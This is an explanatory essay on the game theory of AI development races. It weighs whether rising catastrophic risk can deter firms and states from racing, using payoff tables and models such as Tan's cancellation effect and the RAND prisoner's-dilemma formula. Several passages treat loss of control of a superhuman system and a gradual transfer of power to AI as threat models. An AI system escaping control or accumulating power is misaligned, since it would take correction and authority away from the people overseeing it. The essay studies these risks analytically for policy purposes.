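# Can the growing danger of AI offset its growing value in decisions to hold back?

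## Two pressures on a decision to hold back AI

Companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how fast to go. A laboratory can train its next model as soon as it has the chips, or wait until its researchers understand the last one. A government can subsidise the work, license it or forbid parts of it. Restraint means that a firm or state chooses to develop or deploy AI more slowly than it could, alone or by agreement. Defection means breaking a shared restraint to get ahead of those who keep it. Each rival's best choice depends partly on what it expects the others to do, so much of the writing on the subject uses game theory, the mathematics of such interdependent decisions.

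As AI improves, going slowly means giving up more value, but going fast may also lead to greater losses because better systems can do more harm. Whether the danger can offset the value depends on who bears the harm, who causes it and when they notice.

### What restraint costs

Restraint has an opportunity cost, which is the value a firm or state gives up by going slower. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, considers two cases. If competitors hold back, an actor that accelerates may take the lead and perhaps the whole market. If competitors accelerate, an actor that holds back falls behind, so a firm may lose its market and a state may become strategically weak. Accelerating is therefore advantageous in both cases. Dasdan offers this as an informal argument and does not claim to have proved it for AI in general.

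The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how quickly the stakes have risen. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, it measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept, with human evaluators comparing each result to a professional's work. The index covers 240 projects, which took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. The best agent completed 2.5% of them in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2.

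Revenue has also climbed, with Anthropic taking in nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 12 times its revenue in the same quarter of 2025 and more than it took in during the whole first half of 2026, according to Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*. The company has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). A company with commitments that large has less room to delay selling its next model.

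There are reasons to discount these numbers a little. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that the company went back to an operating loss. And when the research group Epoch AI tried six models, Fable 5.2 among them, on tasks from its own office, none met the standard it sets for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

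More importantly, revenue and test scores measure what AI is worth, but the temptation to defect depends on the prize, meaning the profit, power or security an actor expects to gain by getting *ahead*. If a follower can copy the leader within months, the prize could be modest even if AI is enormously valuable. In July the best Anthropic model led the best OpenAI model tested by about 10 percentage points on the index, and in Anthropic's November comparison the lead was about 20. On this one rough measure, the leader's edge has grown along with the scores, though a lead on a test is only weak evidence of a gain in profit or power.

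### The argument from danger

The counter-argument is that firms and states will hold back out of self-interest, because danger rises with capability. This has respectable precedents. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research institute RAND, cites nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which adversaries limited themselves because they recognized a common risk. The study defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. According to the counter-argument, danger leads to restraint in three ways.

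The risk of catastrophe may become easier to see as AI grows stronger. A weak system gives people little to fear, but a strong one may fail tests in alarming ways or cause a warning shot, a harmful event short of irreversible disaster. Leaders who once thought the danger speculative would then see racing as more dangerous.

Rivals may also threaten sabotage. A state that expects its adversary to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, has a strong reason to wreck the adversary's project first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect racing states to consider both covert sabotage and military strikes. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for a system of deterrence based on that expectation. But sabotage can also result from the race, as well as slow it. In the basic game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the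 Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, yet they end up sabotaging each other.

The remaining channel is mutual vulnerability. If developers lose control of a powerful system, the harm could spread beyond the country that built it. Dasdan calls this risk non-excludable because the winner of the race faces it just as the losers do. Each side then has a reason to want the other to be careful, whatever it thinks of the other's aims.

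### From a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model of a race that nobody wants but nobody can leave. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that gets them first can take 2 from its opponent. If neither builds, both have 0. If only one builds, it ends with 1 and its opponent with −2. If both build, there is a standoff and each ends with −1. Each state does better by building, whether its opponent abstains (1 rather than 0) or builds (−1 rather than −2), so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

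That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side ranks racing alone first, joint restraint second, joint racing third, and holding back alone last. A coordination game has the same order except that joint restraint ranks above racing alone. Each side then prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races.

Abraham and colleagues derive both games from a single formula. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B, from adopting the technology later. Countries that move at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from a catastrophe (misuse, loss of control or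 a great-power conflict).

Before that cost, racing alone improves a country's expected payoff by (½ − x)(A − B), its better odds multiplied by the difference between first and second place. If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game. Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = ¼, purely for illustration. The gain from racing alone is then 2, and the payoffs to either country are these:

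| What the country and its rival do | Payoff when c = 1 | Payoff when c = 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| The country races, its rival holds back | 7 | 5 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |
| The country holds back, its rival races | 3 | 1 |

In its simplest form, the counter-argument works as arithmetic. With the small loss, a country that trusts its rival to hold back still does better by racing, which gets it 7 rather than 6. With the larger loss, racing gets it only 5, so it does better by holding back, which still gets it 6.

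The last two rows show its limit. Against a rival that races, racing beats holding back by 2 points in both columns, because the country incurs c either way. A larger danger therefore makes joint restraint stable, since neither country gains by racing while the other holds back, but joint racing remains stable too. To move from joint racing to joint restraint, each country still has to believe that its rival will also hold back.

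The effect of the danger also depends on which outcomes it makes worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4, joint restraint gives 3 each, joint racing gives 2 each, and holding back alone gives 0. They then argue that a race would be far more dangerous than its advocates admit, and cut the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1. This changes nobody's best choice, because 4 still beats 3 and 1 still beats 0. Showing that a two-sided race would be a disaster therefore does not show that a country would lose by racing alone. Restraint becomes as good a reply to restraint as racing only when they also lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, on the ground that victory may not bring domination. It becomes the better reply when they raise the value of joint restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They ask readers to consider only the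 order of these numbers, not their size, so the tables show what follows from certain beliefs about AI but not whether those beliefs are right.

### Shared danger and private danger

The cost c in the RAND model is a shared danger, meaning harm that falls on all parties no matter who causes it. The usual example is loss of control of an AI system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the same idea. The first player to deploy AGI may take the entire market, but its expected winnings are reduced by the cost of a global catastrophe multiplied by the chance that its system does not do what its makers intended.

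Private danger, such as liability for damages, sanctions or sabotage of the project, falls on the party that defects. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development earns more points in every round whatever the other player does. Two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round and two safe players earn 1, so without any further risk they would have no reason to want joint restraint. The game then adds a risk of ruin that builds up for a player who develops unsafely. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points each multiplied by the chance of escaping ruin. The unsafe pair therefore does worse once the risk passes about 13%. Just above that level, both players have a reason to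 want joint restraint, but unsafe development still earns more in each round and neither player yet has a reason to keep to that restraint.

Law is one way to turn part of a danger to everybody into a cost to the firm that creates it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes firms that deploy AI agents whose work nobody has properly checked. The firms keep the gains, while the risk of a breakdown spreads across the economy. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that charge firms for rare but extreme losses. Sanctions do something similar between states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that enforcement changes the defector's payoffs, but that it would have to be very strong when the prize is as large as AGI.

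### The offset condition and its four tests

Restraint holds only if the extra private loss a party expects from defecting is at least as large as the extra gain. This is the offset condition. The private loss consists of any penalty or sabotage the party brings on itself, plus its own share of a common disaster to the extent that its defection makes that disaster more likely.

For a single kind of disaster, the condition has a short form. Let G be the extra gain from defecting and L the loss that the disaster would inflict on the defector. Let q₁ be the chance of disaster if the party defects and q₀ the chance if it does not. Then restraint requires

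(q₁ − q₀) × L ≥ G.

The total size of a danger can be a poor guide to whether it deters anyone, because a firm deciding whether to break an agreement weighs its gain against the risk its own choice would add. Suppose a firm could gain $10 billion by breaking the agreement and values its own loss in a disaster at $1 trillion. If breaking the agreement would raise the chance of disaster from 2% to 4%, the extra expected loss is $20 billion, and the firm has reason to stay in. If its rivals are already racing and joining them would raise the chance from 30% to 30.5%, the extra expected loss is only $5 billion, so the firm races even though the overall danger is far greater.

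Each term of the inequality leads to a test that any supposed brake on the race has to pass.

L counts only the danger that falls on the decider, so it leaves out harm to bystanders and later generations unless law or conscience makes the decider count it. Dasdan also draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on games with many players. If the gain from defecting and the total harm are both fixed, and each player bears only its share of the harm, the incentive to defect grows as more players join.

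*Does it depend on what that party does?* The relevant quantity is q₁ − q₀, the difference that the party's own choice makes. A penalty for defection easily passes this test if the enforcers can tell who defected. A catastrophe that rivals are likely to cause anyway may fail it, however terrible it would be.

*Does the danger grow as fast as the prize?* In the numerical example above, the difference between first and second place was 8, and a catastrophe cost of 3 was enough to make both countries hold back. If better technology doubles that difference to 16 while the cost rises only to 3.5, the gain from racing alone becomes 4. The two countries are then back in the prisoner's dilemma, at greater risk than before.

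*Is it seen in time?* Firms and governments act on their estimates of all these quantities, and those estimates may be wrong or differ between rivals. In the RAND model, both countries see the same risks and benefits. Dasdan doubts that real actors weigh catastrophic risk as they should, and conjectures that they will give more weight to an immediate and certain loss, such as falling behind, than to a future disaster that is only probable. Evidence of a danger must also arrive before deployment to influence the decision to deploy.

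## When a larger danger makes holding back the better reply

The simplest models of an AI race let each side choose once, without knowing what its rival has chosen. They leave out how rivals in a real race watch and react to each other, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models as a game where two firms can change speed at any moment. But the simple models are enough to work out how large a danger must be, relative to the prize, before holding back becomes the better reply to a rival that also holds back.

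### Safety as a handicap

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that much of the later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team does not care which team succeeds.

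Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. With n teams, it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the change raises the risk of disaster by ε. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), and if this exceeds 1, every team takes full precautions. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a narrow lead gives up precautions to keep it.

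The model can represent a larger danger even though it always gives disaster a value of 0, because the zero point is arbitrary and only the place of defeat on the scale between victory and disaster affects anyone's choice. A worse disaster has the same effect as lower enmity, since it makes losing to a rival look tolerable by comparison. If victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and disaster −1, defeat lies halfway between victory and disaster, which corresponds to e = ½. The two teams that know nothing about capabilities then choose full safety, and the risk disappears.

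Firms could also lower enmity by contract. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profit from AI. If the pledge covers half the profit and firms regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls to 62.5% of its earlier value. If enmity started at 1, a leader that knows it is 0.5 ahead in capability then raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.8. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from joining when the competition is most dangerous, as the argument from danger implies. However, the pledge takes effect only if every firm signs, and a winner might be powerful enough to break it.

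### Income before the prize arrives

In the RAND model, joint restraint becomes stable once the shared loss from a catastrophe, c, exceeds what a country expects to gain by racing alone. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a version in which AGI may take many rounds to arrive. Each country commits to one pace at the outset, and every round without AGI brings an interim return, such as revenue from weaker systems. To deter a country from racing alone, c must now exceed that country's expected gain from coming first plus any extra income it would collect before AGI arrives.

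That extra income can add up. In the earlier numerical example, joint restraint was stable for any c above 2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns. If a lone racer earns 0.5 more in each of those rounds than it would by holding back, that threshold rises to 6.5. The threshold falls instead if careful development earns more in the meantime, but a company that relies on each new model to pay for its computing contracts is unlikely to expect that.

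### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be in a state's own interest. By ASI they mean AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Two states choose once between racing and pausing, and four quantities decide which is better:

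- The capability gap, Δ, is the leading state's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 to a state and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, C, falls on both states. A catastrophe is worth −C to each, whoever causes it.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how unsure the states are about what it takes to build ASI. The higher it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

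If both states follow the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that wins after pausing causes no catastrophe, while a state that wins by racing causes one with probability 15%. Racing also gives a state the equivalent of 0.15 extra units of capability.

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%. But they also note that 38% to 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, and that respondents to an earlier survey put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%.

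Each state has two thresholds. Let ℓ be its chance of losing when both states follow the same policy. It prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × ℓ − 1,

and it prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × ℓ − 1.

Both thresholds rise with ℓ, so the state that is more likely to lose needs a greater fear of catastrophe before it will pause. Together they divide the possibilities into four "worlds". The formulas give the following ranges of C for bitter rivals (W = 1) who are fairly sure what ASI requires (σ = 0.1):

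| Capability gap | Preemption: both race | Trust: both pausing and both racing are stable | Subversion: the leader pauses, the other races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

When two states are equally matched, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A joint pause is therefore stable only if a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, and a catastrophe has to be almost nine times as bad before each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those two thresholds, the states are in a coordination game, and whether each one pauses depends on what it expects the other to do.

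When one state has a clear lead, with a gap of 0.2, it wins 88% of the time if both pause, but the trailing state can raise its own chance from 12% to 38% by racing. When C rises from 1 to 2, the greater danger makes the leader stop racing, while the trailing state, which has less to lose from taking risks, continues.

The thresholds fall when victory matters less or is harder to predict. For equals, the C needed for a stable joint pause drops from 1.59 to 0.81 if W falls to 0.7, and to 0.76 if σ doubles. The thresholds also depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk from racing. The required C would be 2.93 if racing carried a 5% risk and gained a state correspondingly little speed, and 0.58 if the risk were 30%.

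Roussel and colleagues let catastrophe be worse than any geopolitical defeat. They present this as a departure from the 2013 model, but the difference is smaller than it seems, because W and C affect the states' choices only through the ratio W/(1 + C), which is equivalent to enmity. The Trust and Subversion worlds must therefore come from other changes, such as the all-or-nothing choice between racing and pausing.

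A more serious problem is that when both states "pause" in these formulas, one of them still wins the race to ASI, and its system is perfectly safe. A moratorium that delayed ASI without making it safe would be worth less. The model also ends as soon as one state succeeds, though the loser might carry on and cause a catastrophe of its own. The simulations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) suggest how much this could matter. In them, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if two countries race at full speed. If the dangerous period ends for both countries when the first reaches ASI, a mutual pause for safety research cuts that to 27% when it lasts 12 months and to 7% when it lasts 24. But if the follower still has to go through its own takeoff, the 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%.

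### What happens when the prize doubles

A different model gives a simple way to see how fast danger must grow to keep up with the prize. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that states would police with a special processor attached to each AI chip, which could provide verifiable evidence of how the chip behaves. They ask when a state would cheat. Let mutual restraint be worth 1 to each state, and let defeat and catastrophe both be worth 0. Let V be the value of winning the race, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first state to defect wins. The agreement is stable if

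V × (1 − d) × w < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's worked example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as mutual restraint, and the chance of doom is 10%. Since 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, the agreement holds as long as a defector's chance of winning is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. They think quick detection could keep it below that, because a rival that notices the cheating early can join the race before it has fallen far behind.

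If the prize doubles to 3 and the danger stays the same, the limit on w drops to 0.37. The agreement then fails even if cheating gives no head start, because each state would win an even race half the time, and 0.5 is above the limit. To restore the old limit of 0.74, the chance of avoiding catastrophe has to halve from 90% to 45%, which means the chance of catastrophe has to rise from 10% to 55%.

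How realistic such a prize would be depends on what states want. A state that mostly wants to keep what it has would value winning at close to 1, while a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their amount would value it at between 2 and 10. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. If winning were worth 10, the chance of doom would have to be 86.5% to keep the limit at 0.74. The catastrophe could also become worse instead of more likely. With a prize of 3 and a 10% chance of doom, valuing doom at −10 instead of 0 would bring the limit back to 0.74.

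The result is just as sensitive to the value states place on defeat. Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat is worth 0.5 and catastrophe stays at 0, the limit in their original example falls from 0.74 to 0.61.

Aarne and Petrie's inequality also implies that above a certain level of danger, defection would not be justified however likely a state was to win. The paper gives that level as 1/V, apparently by mistake, since the inequality yields 1 − 1/V, or 33% for a prize of 1.5. Aarne and Petrie call this conclusion unrealistic because a state sure of winning could spend some of its lead on making its system safer. Danger would then deter close rivals more than it would deter a state with a large lead.

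A leader is also harder to bring into an agreement. When the prize is 1.5, a state with an 80% chance of winning the open race gains by joining only if the chance of doom is above about 17%. Below that, the trailing state would have to offer concessions to get the leader to join.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

In the doubling exercise, the prize grows and the danger has to catch up. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the prize cannot so easily grow without the danger growing too. They grant the usual premises for a race, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. From these premises they derive three dangers.

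Rivals that see ASI as a threat to their survival have reason to attack a state's ASI project before it is finished. The state would avoid this risk if its rivals did not understand what ASI means, but then it would not need to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres would be hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win the race, but then the race would be close and leave no time to spare for safety.

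The owner could also lose control of a system strong enough to defeat the world's armies. A decisive advantage would require a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Such a jump would also leave researchers the least time to develop new methods of control.

Finally, whoever controlled such a system would have as much power at home as abroad, so an American project might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

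The link between prize and danger is convincing for loss of control, because the AI's strength creates both. It is weaker for the concentration of power, which would be a disaster for most citizens but perhaps not for the few officials or executives in charge of the project. The argument also covers only a race for a decisive weapon. A company may want a larger share of the software market without believing in such a weapon, and its prize can grow without any of these dangers becoming more obvious to it.

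War may not stabilise competition either. Root starts with a basic game of mutual sabotage and adds one complication at a time. Destabilising new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes each make competition worse, but adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create the conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The printed table swaps the last two numbers, which would contradict their description of the game.) With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same, so even far from perfect verification could give it enough confidence to hold back.

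Joint racing always remains stable in the RAND model, but a larger danger reduces the amount of trust that two uncertain countries need to hold back. By the same calculation, the confidence a country needs that its rival will hold back equals the gain from racing alone divided by c. With a gain of 2, the required confidence is 67% when c is 3 and 10% when c is 20.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that solving the technical problem of alignment, meaning getting AI systems to act as their makers intend, would remove only one of several dangers. The others they list are misuse of controllable AI, preventive war, accumulating disruptions that end in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. If these five risks were independent and each had, say, a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 14%. Racing makes these risks harder to reduce.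 If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems, and laws and institutions have less time to adapt.

They take no position on what a state should do if its rival will race regardless. They think that case is unrealistic, and warn that a state that races may convince its rival to race too. In 2025 they did not believe that a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. If those conditions disappear, how to respond to a rival that will race regardless becomes the important question.

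### Whether decision-makers believe the danger

All these arguments assume that the people in charge believe in the danger and count it as their own loss. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a way to check this assumption against what they say. Suppose nothing changes for either side if neither builds superintelligence. Building it alone is then a bad bet if the chance of doom exceeds V/(V + D), where V is the value of winning and D is the harm of doom. That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

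According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it is "not zero". All three run companies that are still building more powerful AI. They may expect their rivals to race anyway, in which case they would have no reason to stop even in a coordination game. They may also value winning more highly than the essay allows for. One reader commented that for an individual leader, fast progress could mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. A leader who thinks that way might risk losing a few decades of life for the chance to gain centuries, so their threshold for holding back could be far above 10%.

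People who become convinced that AI is dangerous may also become convinced that it is valuable. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that once Washington and Beijing take AI seriously enough to worry about safety, they will also realise that economic and military dominance is at stake. If he is right, an alarming demonstration of what AI can do would raise both sides of the offset condition.

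Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. They also cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that more people are worried, but weak evidence about how any government would weigh a catastrophe against the loss of supremacy. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They acknowledge that governments also play domestic political games, in which the next election can matter more than the country's long-term interest.

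Both countries also have to be convinced of the danger. Abraham and colleagues note that their model leaves out differing perceptions. Suppose racing alone is worth 2, and one country puts the harm from a catastrophe at 3 while the other puts it at 1. The less worried country races whatever its rival does. If the more worried country knows this, it races too, because holding back alone would only lose it the lead. The average of their beliefs doesn't matter, because the less worried country can start the race by itself.

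Even full agreement about the danger may not change players' decisions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the point at which a player deploys AGI does not depend on how severe the disaster would be.

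## Why a danger shared by everyone may deter no one

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that the severity of a disaster does not affect deployment. This seems to contradict the RAND model, where a large enough danger makes joint restraint stable. David Tan, a finance researcher, published the paper in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. The result follows from a few lines of algebra, so the assumptions that produce it are fairly easy to identify.

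### How the catastrophe cancels out

The game has two players and ends when one of them, the leader, deploys AGI. The other becomes the follower. Five quantities determine what each of them can expect:

- V is the value of AGI if it works as its makers intend.
- S is the share of that value that goes to the follower. Tan expects it to be close to 0.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- D is the loss that each player suffers if it is not.
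- I is the cost of deployment, which only the leader pays.

The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both, because an AI catastrophe would hurt the follower as much as the leader.

In a race of this kind, a player deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I, and D has disappeared. Players are indifferent between the two roles when

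V = I/((1 − 2S)π).

Once AGI is worth more than this amount, the preemption threshold, each player would rather deploy than let its rival do so, whether the shared danger D is a bad recession or the end of humanity. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

The probability π rises with the time τ the players have spent on safety research: π = 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.3 per year, π reaches 60% after about three years. Tan also lets V fluctuate at random, as financial models do with share prices. But the fluctuations do not affect the threshold, which comes from comparing two payoffs at a single moment.

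### The suicide region

A player could also ask whether deploying AGI is worth the risk at all. The leader's payoff is positive only if V is above

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π),

which Tan calls the survival threshold. This one does depend on D. Suppose the follower gets nothing (S = 0), deployment costs 6, and the AGI has a 60% chance of being safe. The last two columns show what the players can expect if AGI is worth 20:

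| Loss from a disaster, D | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Leader's payoff at V = 20 | Follower's payoff at V = 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 2 | −4 |
| 50 | 10 | 43.3 | −14 | −20 |
| 100 | 10 | 76.7 | −34 | −40 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. Players there deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. When D is 100, the leader expects to lose 34 but deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose 40 as the follower.

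The width of the region is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold. (The paper's Proposition 3 subtracts them in the reverse order, which gives the wrong sign.) In the example, the width grows from 6.7 to 66.7 as D rises from 10 to 100, or by (1 − π)/((1 − S)π) for each extra unit of D. Players do not deploy any earlier as the region widens, since the preemption threshold stays at 10. But a deployment that would have been worthwhile at D = 10 becomes a very bad bet at D = 100, and the players still make it.

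Tan's policy article *Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, gives the example of a product that has a 50% chance of exploding. Nobody would build it in a normal market, but Washington and Beijing might both build it in a race for supremacy, because each fears guaranteed defeat more than a risk it would face even if it held back.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar result in a separate model. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that size, the firms expect to gain.

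### Racing to save the world

The danger stops cancelling if a player thinks it would build AGI more safely than its rival. It then has another reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. With S = 0, leading is better than following by

π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival)).

The last term is the premium, and it grows with D. Suppose a player thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. Its preemption threshold falls from 10 to 8.3 when D is 10, and to zero when D is 60. If D is above 60, the player would do better to deploy an AGI with no commercial value than to let the rival deploy a more dangerous one.

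Tan sees this reasoning in the AI industry. Amodei has argued that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Musk presented xAI as a corrective to less trustworthy competitors. Such beliefs may be sincere, and one may be correct. But if two rivals each believe they are ten percentage points safer than the other, both will deploy earlier, and at least one is wrong. The people most worried about AI could therefore be in the greatest hurry to build it.

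### Why nuclear deterrence looks different

Tan argues that retaliation explains why a larger disaster would deter nuclear war but not AGI deployment. A state that can strike back has little to fear from waiting, since its enemy will not dare to attack. Waiting is therefore worth about 0, however destructive a war would be. Let π now be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. Striking first makes sense only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

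That is the survival threshold with S = 0, so with the same numbers it rises from 16.7 to 76.7. If a first strike has only a 10% chance of success, the threshold is 150 when D is 10 and 960 when D is 100. In Tan's AGI race, by contrast, the follower cannot retaliate against a leader that succeeds, and holding back does not protect the follower from a leader that fails.

Much of the contrast comes from assuming that the nuclear state's rival will wait, while the AGI developer's rival will deploy. Nuclear deterrence looks much weaker if a state expects an attack. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example in which two states each get 0 if neither attacks, and a state that attacks alone gets −2 because of retaliation. But a state that expects an attack gets −4 by attacking too and −5 by refraining, since its own strike may destroy some of the enemy's weapons. Fear that the other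 side will move first can therefore start a nuclear war as well as an AI race. Still, Tan is right that a reliable second strike gives each side a good reason to expect the other to wait, and that AGI developers have no obvious equivalent.

### Greater fear without greater caution

Tan expects that a limited AI disaster, or warning shot, would not by itself shock governments into cooperating, though some people hope it would. It might convince both players that D is larger than they had thought, but D does not affect the preemption threshold. If each player also believes that its own systems are safer than the other's, a warning shot speeds up the race by raising the saviour premium. In Tan's view, it would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable.

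This prediction depends on what people learn from the accident. They might conclude that AI systems are harder to control than they had thought, which would lower π rather than raise D. A lower π does raise the preemption threshold, because the leader collects the prize only if its AGI is safe. In the example, the threshold rises from 10 to 20 if the players' confidence in their systems drops from 60% to 30%. So even in Tan's model a warning shot can delay deployment, though the delay would be short if the value of AGI is rising fast.

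Fear may also fail to lead to caution for a reason that would apply even without a rival. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that people who expect humanity to die out soon have less reason to invest in the future. Suppose people care about their descendants as much as themselves, and the population is constant. If they believe the risk of extinction is M per year, they multiply the value of a benefit t years away by (1 − M)^t. A benefit 30 years away keeps 97% of its value if M is 0.1%, but only 55% if M is 2%. The ordinary risk of dying has no such effect on these people, because their children can enjoy the benefit in their place, whereas extinction would kill their children too.

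A greater threat could make people more impatient and therefore less willing to fund safety research, treaties and inspections, which are all investments in the future. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will work, because these also lower the risk that causes the impatience.

Their formula suggests that the exception is weaker when much of the danger is outside one's control. If the yearly risk is a constant M, humanity can expect about 1/M more years. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% raises this expected time from 50 years to 100, but cutting it from 10% to 9% raises it only from 10 years to 11. A country that could remove one percentage point of risk by holding back would gain far less if its rivals were creating most of the danger.

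This result is theoretical, and Growiec and Prettner did not test whether people who worry about extinction save less or vote for more short-sighted policies. It is independent of the cancellation effect, which holds no matter how patient the players are.

### Making the danger private or sharing the prize

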